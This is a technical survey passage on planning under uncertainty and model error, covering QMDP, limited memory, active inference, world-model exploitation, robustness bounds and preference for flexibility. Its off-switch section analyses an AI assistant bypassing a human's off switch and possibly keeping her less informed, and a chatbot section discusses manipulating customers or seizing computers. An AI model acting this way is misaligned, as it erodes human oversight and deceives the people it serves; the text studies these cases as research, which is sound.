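Arora and colleagues also claim that planners of this kind never listen in the tiger problem, but this doesn't follow from their own numbers. With their rewards of 100 for the safe door, 0 for the tiger's door and −1 for listening, QMDP's formula gives listening a value of 99 and either door a value of 50, so QMDP listens. Hauskrecht notes that QMDP may choose investigative actions even where an agent that could see the full state never would. With the rewards from the earlier version of the problem, QMDP listens until one door has three more reports than the other, as the best plan does, although it overestimates its expected reward as 9 instead of 5.2.

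But QMDP listens only because listening puts off the choice with the smallest penalty. If the agent could also wait, with a penalty of 0.5 and learning nothing, QMDP would value waiting at 9.5 and listening at 9, so the agent would wait at every step.

Arora and colleagues' second example supports their argument better. A drone searches nine cells for a car. It can rise, which costs 2 and lets it see every cell, or move to a neighbouring cell, which costs 1. QMDP chooses to move because it assumes the drone will learn the car's location on the way.

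### Forgetting which option to use

Suppose a sign at the start of the fork shows where each exit leads, and J is 20 steps away. At each step the agent has a 5 per cent chance of forgetting the sign. It has a 36 per cent chance of still remembering the sign when it reaches J, and otherwise it guesses, so it takes the correct exit 68 per cent of the time. An agent that allows for forgetting goes right with probability 0.56. An agent that wrongly expects to remember goes right with probability 2/3, as QMDP does.

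Limited memory also caps the number of useful options, just as a signal with few possible values does. An agent with three bits of memory has eight memory states, so its probability of going right can't exceed 8/9, even if the sign is perfect and J has a thousand exits.

Hauskrecht describes an agent with limited memory as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory states, an action for each and a rule for moving between them after an observation. No controller can do better than the best policy based on beliefs. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for an agent with no memory, which reacts only to its current observation, so limiting memory doesn't necessarily make planning easy.

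Choosing at random can help an agent with little memory. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) mentions that randomising can reduce the memory a policy needs, and Hauskrecht reports that randomised controllers usually perform far better than deterministic ones. Suppose one exit from J leads to a good final state and the other leads back to J. An agent without memory that always takes the same exit has an even chance of looping forever. If it tosses a coin each time, it gets out after two attempts on average. With one bit of memory, it could try the other exit after the first led back to J.

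### Seeking options in a grid with hidden food

The planners above keep options open to get reward. The agents in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, have no external reward, and one of them values the variety of its own future behaviour directly.

The agent lives in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a full source gives 15, and the agent can store at most 30. When its energy reaches zero, it dies and can no longer move. The hidden state is whether each source contains food. A full source has a 20 per cent chance of becoming empty at each step, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only when standing on it, since observations elsewhere are pure noise. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote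 compare three ways of acting on those beliefs.

- The maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote helped to develop, tells the agent to maximise the discounted randomness of its future actions. In this experiment its value function is the soft value of maximum-entropy planning with every reward set to zero and a temperature of 1. Death has no value because a dead agent has only one action.
- Active inference tells the agent to avoid states it doesn't prefer, in this case zero energy, and places where observations are ambiguous. An inverse temperature $d$ sets how strictly it follows these aims.
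- Empowerment measures the agent's influence over its observations five steps ahead.

The maximum-occupancy agent moved continually between the two food sources. With more than 15 units of energy it wandered widely, and below that it headed for food. The active inference agent explored most of the grid at $d=0.5$ but survived for only 539 steps on average. At $d=10$ it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8 per cent of them at one source.

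At $d=0.8$, the active-inference agent lived about as long as the maximum-occupancy agent and chose its actions about as randomly, so the two can be compared more closely.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Two agents can have equally random policies and still differ greatly in how much of their world they use. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the maximum-occupancy agent achieves both survival and exploration, while the active-inference agent trades one for the other. The data fit this conclusion, but the active-inference results also depend on the penalty for death. A penalty consistent with the active-inference agent's stated preferences would be about 1,382. They used 100 because the larger value made the agent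 survive longer but explore much less.

The experiment can't separate the search for food from the search for information, because the agent gains information only at the food sources. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference to explore more widely in worlds where more places are uncertain. They found similar results when they repeated the tests with food that depletes when the agent visits. But with the parameter values they list, a visited source empties at the same rate as an unvisited one, so unless one value is a misprint, these results add no independent support.

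The empowerment agent stayed near one source, but the comparison is weak evidence about empowerment in general. The sources are eight steps apart and the agent looks only five steps ahead, so from one source it can't take the other into account. Looking ten steps ahead would mean considering nearly ten million action sequences from each state instead of 3,125, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged too much computation. The agent may therefore have stayed put because of its limited computing power rather than its empowerment objective.

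### When someone else makes the later choice

On the fork, the agent that reaches J also chooses the exit. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a human makes the later choice. An AI assistant can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human either allow the action or switch the assistant off. Waiting keeps both outcomes open but gives the human control over which one happens. Both players receive the same payoff, and in the original game the human knows everything the assistant knows, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting.

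In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player have private information. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it gives 0.

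| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. This is the unique best pair of policies, so the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

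The assistant can always wait if the human's information already covers everything relevant that the assistant observes, and it never needs to wait if its own information covers the human's. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can wait less when the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, running type A code has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 respectively, and running type B has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always waits, for an average of 1. If she sees the full number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, for an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

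This happens because better information lets the players run the code in combinations of cases they couldn't single out before. With the full version number, they can run it in every case except the one that has a payoff of −5. To do that, the human must know that the code is type B, which the assistant signals by waiting. For similar reasons, giving the assistant less information, or letting it send more messages, can also make it wait less. If the human doesn't account for what waiting implies, giving her better information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

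These results come from small constructed games, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also assume that the game has a single round, that the human is rational and that asking her does not lower the payoff. Within the model, bypassing the switch is good for the human by definition, because it raises the payoff she shares with the agent. It becomes a concern if that payoff leaves out something she cares about.

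Garber and colleagues mainly study optimal play, and show that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard. An assistant that plans with a shortcut may defer for the wrong reasons. Suppose the assistant in the file-deletion game reasons like QMDP and expects the human to know both the version and the code after one step. It then values waiting at 1.5 with legacy code and 2.5 with modern code, compared with 1 and 0 for running the code immediately, so it always waits, and the players get 1 instead of 7/4. An open-loop assistant, which ignores that the human's decision will depend on the version, gains nothing by waiting in either case.

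## Planning with a wrong model

The agents facing unmarked exits lacked information, but their beliefs about the odds were correct. For example, a signal they believed was right 70 per cent of the time was in fact right that often. A model that an agent learns from experience or gets from a designer may be wrong. The simplest way to plan with such a model is to treat it as true, which researchers call certainty equivalence.

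A patient planner whose model has $N$ final states beyond J goes right with probability $N/(N+1)$, however many there really are, but the reward it gets depends on the world. Suppose the world contains only R1 and R2, any extra final states in the model also have uniform rewards, and the agent sees the real exits when it reaches J and plans again.

| Final states on the right, in the model | Probability of going right | Average final reward |
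|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

An agent with an option missing from its model goes left too often, and it may never find out, because it doesn't see J when it goes left. An agent with imaginary options goes right too often. Even if it discovers the mistake at J, it has already given up L. If it doesn't notice in time, it loses more reward. If the imaginary third exit really leads to a state worth 0, and the agent takes it, the average reward falls from 0.73 to 0.60.

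A model can also contain the right states with the wrong probabilities. Suppose the bridge to J collapses with probability $p$, leaving the agent permanently in a state worth 0. With a correct model, the agent goes right with probability $\tfrac23(1-p)$, which is 1/2 when $p$ is 1/4. If its model wrongly sets $p$ to 0, the agent still goes right with probability 2/3.

### How learned models lose options and invent them

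The simplest way to learn a model is to count how often each action has led to each state. If a transition happens on average once in 100 tries, an agent that has tried the action 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen it. In that case, its model gives the transition a probability of zero. The agent then goes right too often if the unseen transition is the collapse of the bridge, and too rarely if it is the opening of a stiff door at J, which the agent could keep pushing until it gave way.

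Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, learned models this way in small random environments. Each environment had ten states and two actions, and each action in a state could lead to five states, making 100 possible transitions. The smallest data sets contained 50 steps, so they could include at most half of these transitions. If an action was never tried in a state, the model gave all ten states an equal probability of coming next. This default is reasonable, but it adds options that don't exist, since an untried action at a dead end appears to lead out of it.

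Some models can't represent chance. In an experiment in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent's chosen action didn't happen a quarter of the time, but its world model (a learned model that predicts the results of actions) was deterministic, so it couldn't account for this. Models that generate video have a milder form of the problem. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models that favour high-probability events in planning, and assigns rare and disruptive events to a later generation of models.

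The coverage of the data matters as well as the amount. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) warns that planning in a model learned from demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad, because the demonstrations may not cover the whole environment. If every demonstrator at the fork went left, even a million demonstrations would contain no data on J's exits.

### Planners that exploit the model's mistakes

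A planner that picks the action with the best predicted result favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Noisy value estimates cause the same bias, but here the errors are in the model's predictions of where actions lead. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, which the planner then selects.

*Modeling What Changes* (2026) found two kinds of error about options in one experiment. A planner had to push an object to a target. With a perfect simulator it succeeded every time, in about 11 steps. With either of two learned models it never succeeded, although random actions worked 15 per cent of the time. One model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres without being touched, so it included options that didn't exist. The other predicted no movement in the situations the planner evaluated,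 so the real options were missing. Retraining on more varied data raised the success rate with the second model to 23 per cent, which was not significantly better than random actions, and left the rate with the first at zero.

More computation can make a planner more likely to exploit errors in its model. On the fork, suppose L is worth 0.7 and every real final state on the right is worth 0.6, but one in a hundred of the routes in the model is false and is predicted to be worth 0.9. A planner goes right 10 per cent of the time if it examines ten routes, 63 per cent if it examines a hundred, and almost always if it examines five hundred. The limited planner does better here because it probably won't find a false route.

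Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. Their main planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and continues for 30 rounds. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task with a wall and a door, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one case, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall.

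Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, so longer search isn't always harmful. Where it was harmful, the model's predictions gave little warning. In the wall task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as a coin toss. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the failure rate on previously solved problems from 52 to 37 per cent in the wall task. It had no effect in a robot-arm task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

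Plans can fail for reasons other than model error. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing a learned model with the true dynamics barely improved a planner with a limited search budget, and made it worse on one task. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), planning reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes this drop to the objective the planner was minimising rather than to accumulating model errors, and the least accurate of three versions of the model was the best at reaching distant goals.

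*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable, for a given goal, if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all as equal. This remains true when the comparison is limited to near-optimal policies.

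The result is less alarming than it sounds, because an exploitable model can still lead a planner to the right choice. Suppose L is worth 0.7 and the two exits from J are worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the model's only error is to value the better exit at 0.65. A policy that goes right and takes the better exit 60 per cent of the time, and the worse exit otherwise, is worth 0.48, but the model values it at 0.51. A policy that picks L or the worse exit with equal probability is worth 0.5, and the model values it correctly. The model therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order and counts as exploitable. But it still ranks going left to L first, so a planner that uses it goes left, which is the best choice.

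### How much a wrong model can cost

The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in any reward. For each state and action, add up the errors in the probabilities of all the next states, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest such total. Then for every policy and starting state,

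$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. An error in the rewards can add an error of up to $\epsilon_R$ at each of those steps, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the transitions can put up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states at each step, and each time this can affect up to a whole horizon's worth of later reward, so its effect grows with the square of the horizon.

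The lemma overstates the damage at long horizons because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, which gives the bound

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

They also construct a pair of environments with exactly this error, so no tighter general bound is possible. The table shows both bounds as a share of the highest possible value, for a model with correct rewards that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

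| $\gamma$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.91 |

If a model's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the true value, an agent that plans with the model will choose a policy worth at most 2ε less than the best one. The estimate can be up to ε too high for the chosen policy and up to ε too low for the best policy.

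In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the misplaced probability goes to a state with no further reward, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. If a model wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance of entering such a state at every step, an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ plans as if $\gamma$ were 0.98. For a junction ten steps away, this lowers the probability of going right from 0.65 to 0.64.

Errors build up more slowly when only the final outcome counts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if the model misplaces at most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability at each of $H$ steps, the error in an outcome's predicted value is at most $\min\{1,H\epsilon\}$, plus any error in judging the outcome itself. For a junction ten steps away, with 1 per cent misplaced per step, this bound is about 0.1. A patient planner is then certain to take the better branch if the two branches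 differ in value by more than 0.2, as they do for 64 per cent of goals when rewards are drawn uniformly at random. For the other goals, the planner may still choose correctly, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose the designer tolerates the model ranking two policies in the wrong order unless one policy is better by more than 1 unit of total reward in the model and worse by more than 1 unit in the world. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability per step, the longest effective horizon that is guaranteed to stay within this tolerance is 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate allows 101 steps, so planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires roughly a hundred times the accuracy.

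### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate an agent, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from the one the agent uses for planning. With a correct model, the two should be equal. Jiang and colleagues show that when the model is learned from little data, planning with a discount factor below $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ can lead to higher reward, even with unlimited computation.

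Their explanation is overfitting. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transitions. At $\gamma=0$ there is only one (if no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward), because transitions don't affect which action is best. The count never falls as $\gamma$ rises, and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 it includes nearly every policy. A planner with a high $\gamma$ therefore chooses among far more policies, and with little data it is more likely to pick one that fits the noise in the sample.

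They prove a two-part bound on the resulting loss. The first part is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, which shrinks as the planning factor approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from using a wrong model, which grows with the planning factor and shrinks with more data. This suggests that an intermediate planning factor is best, but the bound is too loose to locate it. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$, no policy can have a value above 100, and at a planning factor of 0.9 the first part alone is 90.

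The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and learned models from 5 to 50 short runs in each. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it never exceeded about 0.65. They found the same pattern in a tree-search program with an accurate simulator when they varied the number of simulations instead of the amount of data. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

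A lower planning factor also weakens the tendency to keep options open. For a junction ten steps away, the earlier formula $1/2+\gamma^k/6$ shows that lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the probability of going right from about 0.65 to 0.56, and lowering it to 0.6 reduces the probability to 0.501. The agent's goals are the same, but it gives distant options little weight when planning because its predictions about them are unreliable.

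Whether this is a good trade depends on the environment. In Jiang and colleagues' random environments, every action can lead to half of the states, so few choices are hard to undo and a short-sighted planner loses little. Every choice in the fork is permanent, but with a correct model and uniform rewards, planning at 0.9 lowers the average final reward only from 0.75 to 0.73, because the planner mostly errs when the branches have similar values. The loss would be larger if L were a disaster that looked harmless for the first ten steps.

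A single low discount factor also makes an agent ignore distant options that it models well, along with those it models poorly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the planning horizon for each state according to the accumulated model error around it. In the fork example, an agent using this method could consider R1 and R2 if it knew the road to J well, and disregard them if it didn't.

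### Is a chatbot's environment the text or the world?

The number of options depends on what counts as a state. In an online discussion of the 2021 theorems, Turner and a critic disagreed about how this applies to a sales chatbot. Suppose the state is all the text the customer and the chatbot have written, and the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the window. Every state then offers the same number of continuations, as in the action log example, so all states have equal POWER if the rewards for different texts are independent.

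The critic objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot rewarded for payments might find a message that manipulates the customer or takes over computers, and then stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this argument switches models. In the text model, nothing that happens in the world gives the chatbot more or fewer messages to choose from, so most goals over texts give it no reason to take over anything. If the model includes customers, computers and ways to stop the chatbot, the chatbot's options can differ from state to state, and the theorems may apply.

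Part of the disagreement was about how to count goals. Turner was talking about most goals, while the critic was talking about the single goal of maximising payments, for which a manipulative message could be optimal under either description. The critic also thought simpler goals should count for more.

Turner also argued that once engineers have decided what an agent observes and how its outputs take effect, the dynamics of the world determine the rest of the model, so theorists are not free to choose the states. For example, anyone can check how Pac-Man encodes its game-over screen and see that the screen does not stand for an astronomical number of different states. Another participant objected that engineers still choose the encoding. Turner agreed that several encodings are possible, but argued that each one leads to a definite prediction about the agent built with it.

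This settles which model describes the agent's interface, but the agent plans with whatever model it has learned. A chatbot that only reads and writes text may have learned a great deal about customers and computers from that text. Suppose the left branch of the fork is a reply that makes the customer leave, and the right branch is a reply that keeps two possible sales open. A patient chatbot that models only the text, with equally many continuations after each reply, goes right for half of random goals over texts. One that models the sales, and has goals about them, goes right for two-thirds. The left reply makes the customer leave whichever model the chatbot uses, so the first chatbot can lose real options that its model doesn't contain.

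### How wrong a competent agent's model can be

An agent that succeeds at many different tasks presumably knows something about its environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) formalized this for deterministic agents that see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their actions and agents that cannot see the full state.

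The theorem concerns goals that consist of a series of events, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and then landing in a particular next state, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the length of its longest series. The agent must achieve every goal up to some depth with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, where $\delta$ is below 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the environment can then work out its transition probabilities from the agent's choices:

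1. Pick a state, an action and a possible next state. Call the unknown probability of that transition $p$.
2. Offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with action $a$, and the transition must then happen at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts. Or it can begin with action $b$, and the transition must happen more than $k$ times.
3. See which action the agent is more likely to begin with, and repeat for every $k$.
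4. Find the value of $k$ at which the agent's preference switches, and divide it by $n$ to estimate $p$.

With $L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,$$

for an agent that is competent at goals of depth $2n+1$. If $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, this locates a probability of 1/2 to within 0.08. With $n=10{,}000$, the error is below 0.01.

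Competence at long goals therefore rules out large errors about common transitions, but not about rare ones. At $n=100$, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is 0.019, so the theorem allows an estimate of zero. It would exclude zero only if the agent were competent at goals more than 8,000 events deep. In another version of the proof, Cifuentes estimates sufficiently rare transitions as zero. Rare transitions are also the ones that a model learned by counting is most likely to miss.

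As Cifuentes makes clear, the extension to hidden states is weaker than its title suggests. The goals concern the true states, even if the agent can't see them, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent can pursue them optimally by moving at random after its first action. It only has to know which of two events is more likely. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals concern only its observations may need no knowledge of the hidden world. For example, if every state looks the same, the best way to pursue such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

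The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes the fork, because nothing leads out of L, R1 or R2. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on the agent returning to the same state repeatedly. Adding a road from each final state back to the start would satisfy the assumption, but the agent could then still reach R1 and R2 after going left. For permanent choices, where keeping options open matters most, the theorem sets no limit on how wrong a competent agent's model can be.

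## Agents that allow for errors in their model

An agent that knows its model may be wrong can plan for errors, and whether it then keeps more or fewer options open depends on where it expects them. It has a reason to keep several outcomes within reach if it suspects that any one of them may turn out to be unavailable, but if it doubts what its model predicts about how to reach those outcomes, it has a reason to settle for one it already knows.

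### Planning for the worst model

A robust planner works with a set of models instead of one. It judges each plan by the model under which that plan does worst, and chooses the plan whose worst case is best. When it plans step by step, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s').$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of all probability distributions over the next state that the planner considers plausible. The minimum works like an adversary who sees the agent's action and then picks the distribution in this set that is worst for the agent.

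Suppose the right branch of the fork leads to $N$ final states, and an adversary can disable $b$ final states in whichever branch the agent takes. A disabled state is worth 0, and the agent learns at J which states still work. The adversary disables the best $b$, so the agent gets the next best, which is worth $(N-b)/(N+1)$ on average for uniform rewards. The left branch leads only to L, so it is worth 0 once $b$ is 1. A robust planner that allows for one failure therefore goes right for every goal, even when L has a reward of 0.99 and the right branch has only two final states, with rewards of 0.02 and 0.01.

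If the planner trusts L and doubts only the other side, planning robustly makes it less likely to keep its options open. With two exits and one possible failure, J is worth the lower of R1 and R2, so the planner goes right only when both exceed L. That happens in two of the six arrangements of any three distinct rewards, so in every orbit the planner goes left twice as often as right. Adding exits restores the preference for the right, but it doesn't help much if the planner doubts the road to J, because losing that road cuts off every exit at once.

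| What the robust planner fears | Goes right, $N=2$ | Goes right, $N=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| One final state fails, in either branch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One final state on the right fails | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| The road to J fails up to half the time | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| The road to J fails | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy also pays for an agent that goes by averages. Let each final state of the original fork fail independently with probability $p$. The left branch is then worth $(1-p)L$, and the right branch is worth $(1-p)(M+pm)$, where $M$ and $m$ are the higher and lower rewards behind J. The probability of going right is

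$$\frac{2+3p}{3+3p},$$

which rises from 0.67 when nothing fails to 0.70 at $p=0.1$ and 0.78 at $p=0.5$.

In both calculations, the agent learns of the failure while it can still choose another exit. If the adversary can wait until the agent has picked an exit and then make that exit fail, every exit is worth 0, and having a hundred of them is no better than L.

Small doubts about each step add up over a long path. Suppose a patient robust planner trusts L but allows for a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each of the 21 steps to a final state beyond a junction 20 steps away. It then discounts everything beyond the junction by about a fifth and goes right with probability 0.54 instead of 2/3.

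### Waiting when the odds are unknown

Economists have studied robust choice in problems where an agent can commit now or wait. They call uncertainty "risk" when the agent knows the odds, and "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty" when the agent has several probability distributions in mind and no way to rank them. Most people treat the two differently. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A robust planner makes the same choice, because in the worst case the second urn contains no red balls.

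*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) considers a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The firm can build now or wait a year to see whether the market booms or slumps, and it can't recover the cost of the factory. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 35 this year, then 180 in a boom or 40 in a slump, with no interest. A firm that waits loses this year's 35 but builds only in a boom. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers.

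| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Boom has probability 1/2 | 45 | 40 |
| Same odds, but profits of 200 or 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Probability of boom may be as low as 1/4 | 10 | 20 |

Greater risk and greater ambiguity both make the firm wait, but for different reasons. Greater risk raises the value of waiting, because a firm that waits can gain from better booms and avoid worse slumps. Greater ambiguity lowers the value of waiting, but it lowers the value of building now by more. This is because a firm that waits can still decide not to build, which is worth 0 whatever the odds are.

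Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, found cases where ambiguity has the opposite effect. In their example, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by 50 per cent in each of the next two periods. The investor discounts each period by a factor of 0.2. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing would bring 5. A second rise would take it to 225. If a rise has probability 1/2, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits for the second rise. If the investor fears that the probability may be only 1/4, waiting is worth 4, so the investor invests after the first rise.

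The difference lies in what happens after the commitment. Miao and Wang's investor receives a known sum as soon as it invests, so only waiting exposes it to the unknown odds. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm depends on the unknown market most heavily once it has built. Miao and Wang derive both results from one model. Let the agent see a new value $x$ each period, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let it give weight $\varepsilon$ to the worst possible distribution. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can take $x$ once and stop accepts any value above the threshold $x^*$ given by

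$$x^*=4.5\,(1-\varepsilon)(1-x^*)^2.$$

The threshold falls from 0.63 without ambiguity to 0.52 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 0 at $\varepsilon=1$, where the agent takes whatever comes first. In a second case, $x$ is only the first profit from a project that costs 5 and yields a new random profit every period afterwards. The threshold for investing then rises from 0.76 at $\varepsilon=0$ to 0.96 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the agent never invests when $\varepsilon$ is above 1/9.

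The same comparison determines when a firm leaves its industry. Ambiguity about future profits makes it leave sooner, and ambiguity about what it will get for leaving makes it stay longer. When both are ambiguous, either effect can be larger. On the fork, L with a known reward is like the known sum, so doubts about the right branch make the agent go left. If the agent knows less about L than about R1 and R2, ambiguity makes it go right.

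There is some evidence that people respond as in the first case. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack compared estimates of the volatility and ambiguity of share prices with the dates on which executives exercised their options. Volatility made executives hold their options longer, and ambiguity made them exercise earlier. This fits Miao and Wang's account if exercising reduces the executives' exposure to the share price, as it does when they sell the shares at once.

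In some of these models, robust planning is simple. As *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* explains, the agent replaces its uncertain estimate with the worst value and then plans as usual. In Nishimura and Ozaki's full model, where profits grow at an average rate $\mu$ with volatility $\sigma$, the firm plans as if the rate were $\mu-\kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ measures ambiguity. This shortcut works only if the same value is worst for every plan. It doesn't work on the fork with an adversary who disables the best exit, because the best exit depends on the goal.

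### Flexibility without a list of reasons

A robust planner has to know which errors to allow for, but people also keep options open in case something happens that they can't describe in advance. Choice theorists model this with an agent's ranking of menus, which are sets from which it will later pick one item.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, required that a menu be at least as good as any part of it. He also allowed a combined menu to be strictly better than each of the menus that make it up. An agent that already knows its later choice could never rank menus that way, because the item it will pick is in one of the two parts. Kreps showed that an agent with suitable preferences acts as if it were uncertain about its own future tastes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, builds on this result, and gives the representation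 in the form

$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\max_{x\in A}u_s(x).$$

Each $s$ is a possible future taste, $\mu(s)$ is its weight, and $u_s(x)$ is the value of item $x$ to an agent with that taste. Suppose exit R1 is worth 1 and exit R2 is worth 0 under one taste, and the reverse is true under a second, equally likely taste. Then each exit alone is worth 1/2, and the two together are worth 1. The formula also implies that if adding an item to a menu brings no gain, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first brings no gain either.

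An observer infers these tastes from how the agent ranks menus, so the agent never has to name them. The theory represents unforeseen contingencies in this way. Nehring (1999) describes uncertainty about future preferences as reflecting unforeseen contingencies that the agent anticipates. Suppose that in an agent's explicit model R1 is always better than R2, but the agent would still give up as much as 0.04 in value to keep R2 available. It acts as if there were, for example, a 5 per cent chance that R1 will turn out worthless while R2 is worth 0.8.

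A 10 per cent chance of a gain of 0.4 would also explain the payment, since only the product of weight and value affects the ranking. Sadowski points out that representations of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs, so he adds outside information to the model to tell them apart.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended the approach in 2001 to menus of lotteries. Under their assumptions, the set of possible future tastes is unique, and its size measures how uncertain the agent is about what may happen. Their theory also covers agents that prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather not have cake in the house. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later found that two of the original axioms were too weak for the results and replaced them with stronger ones in a corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*.

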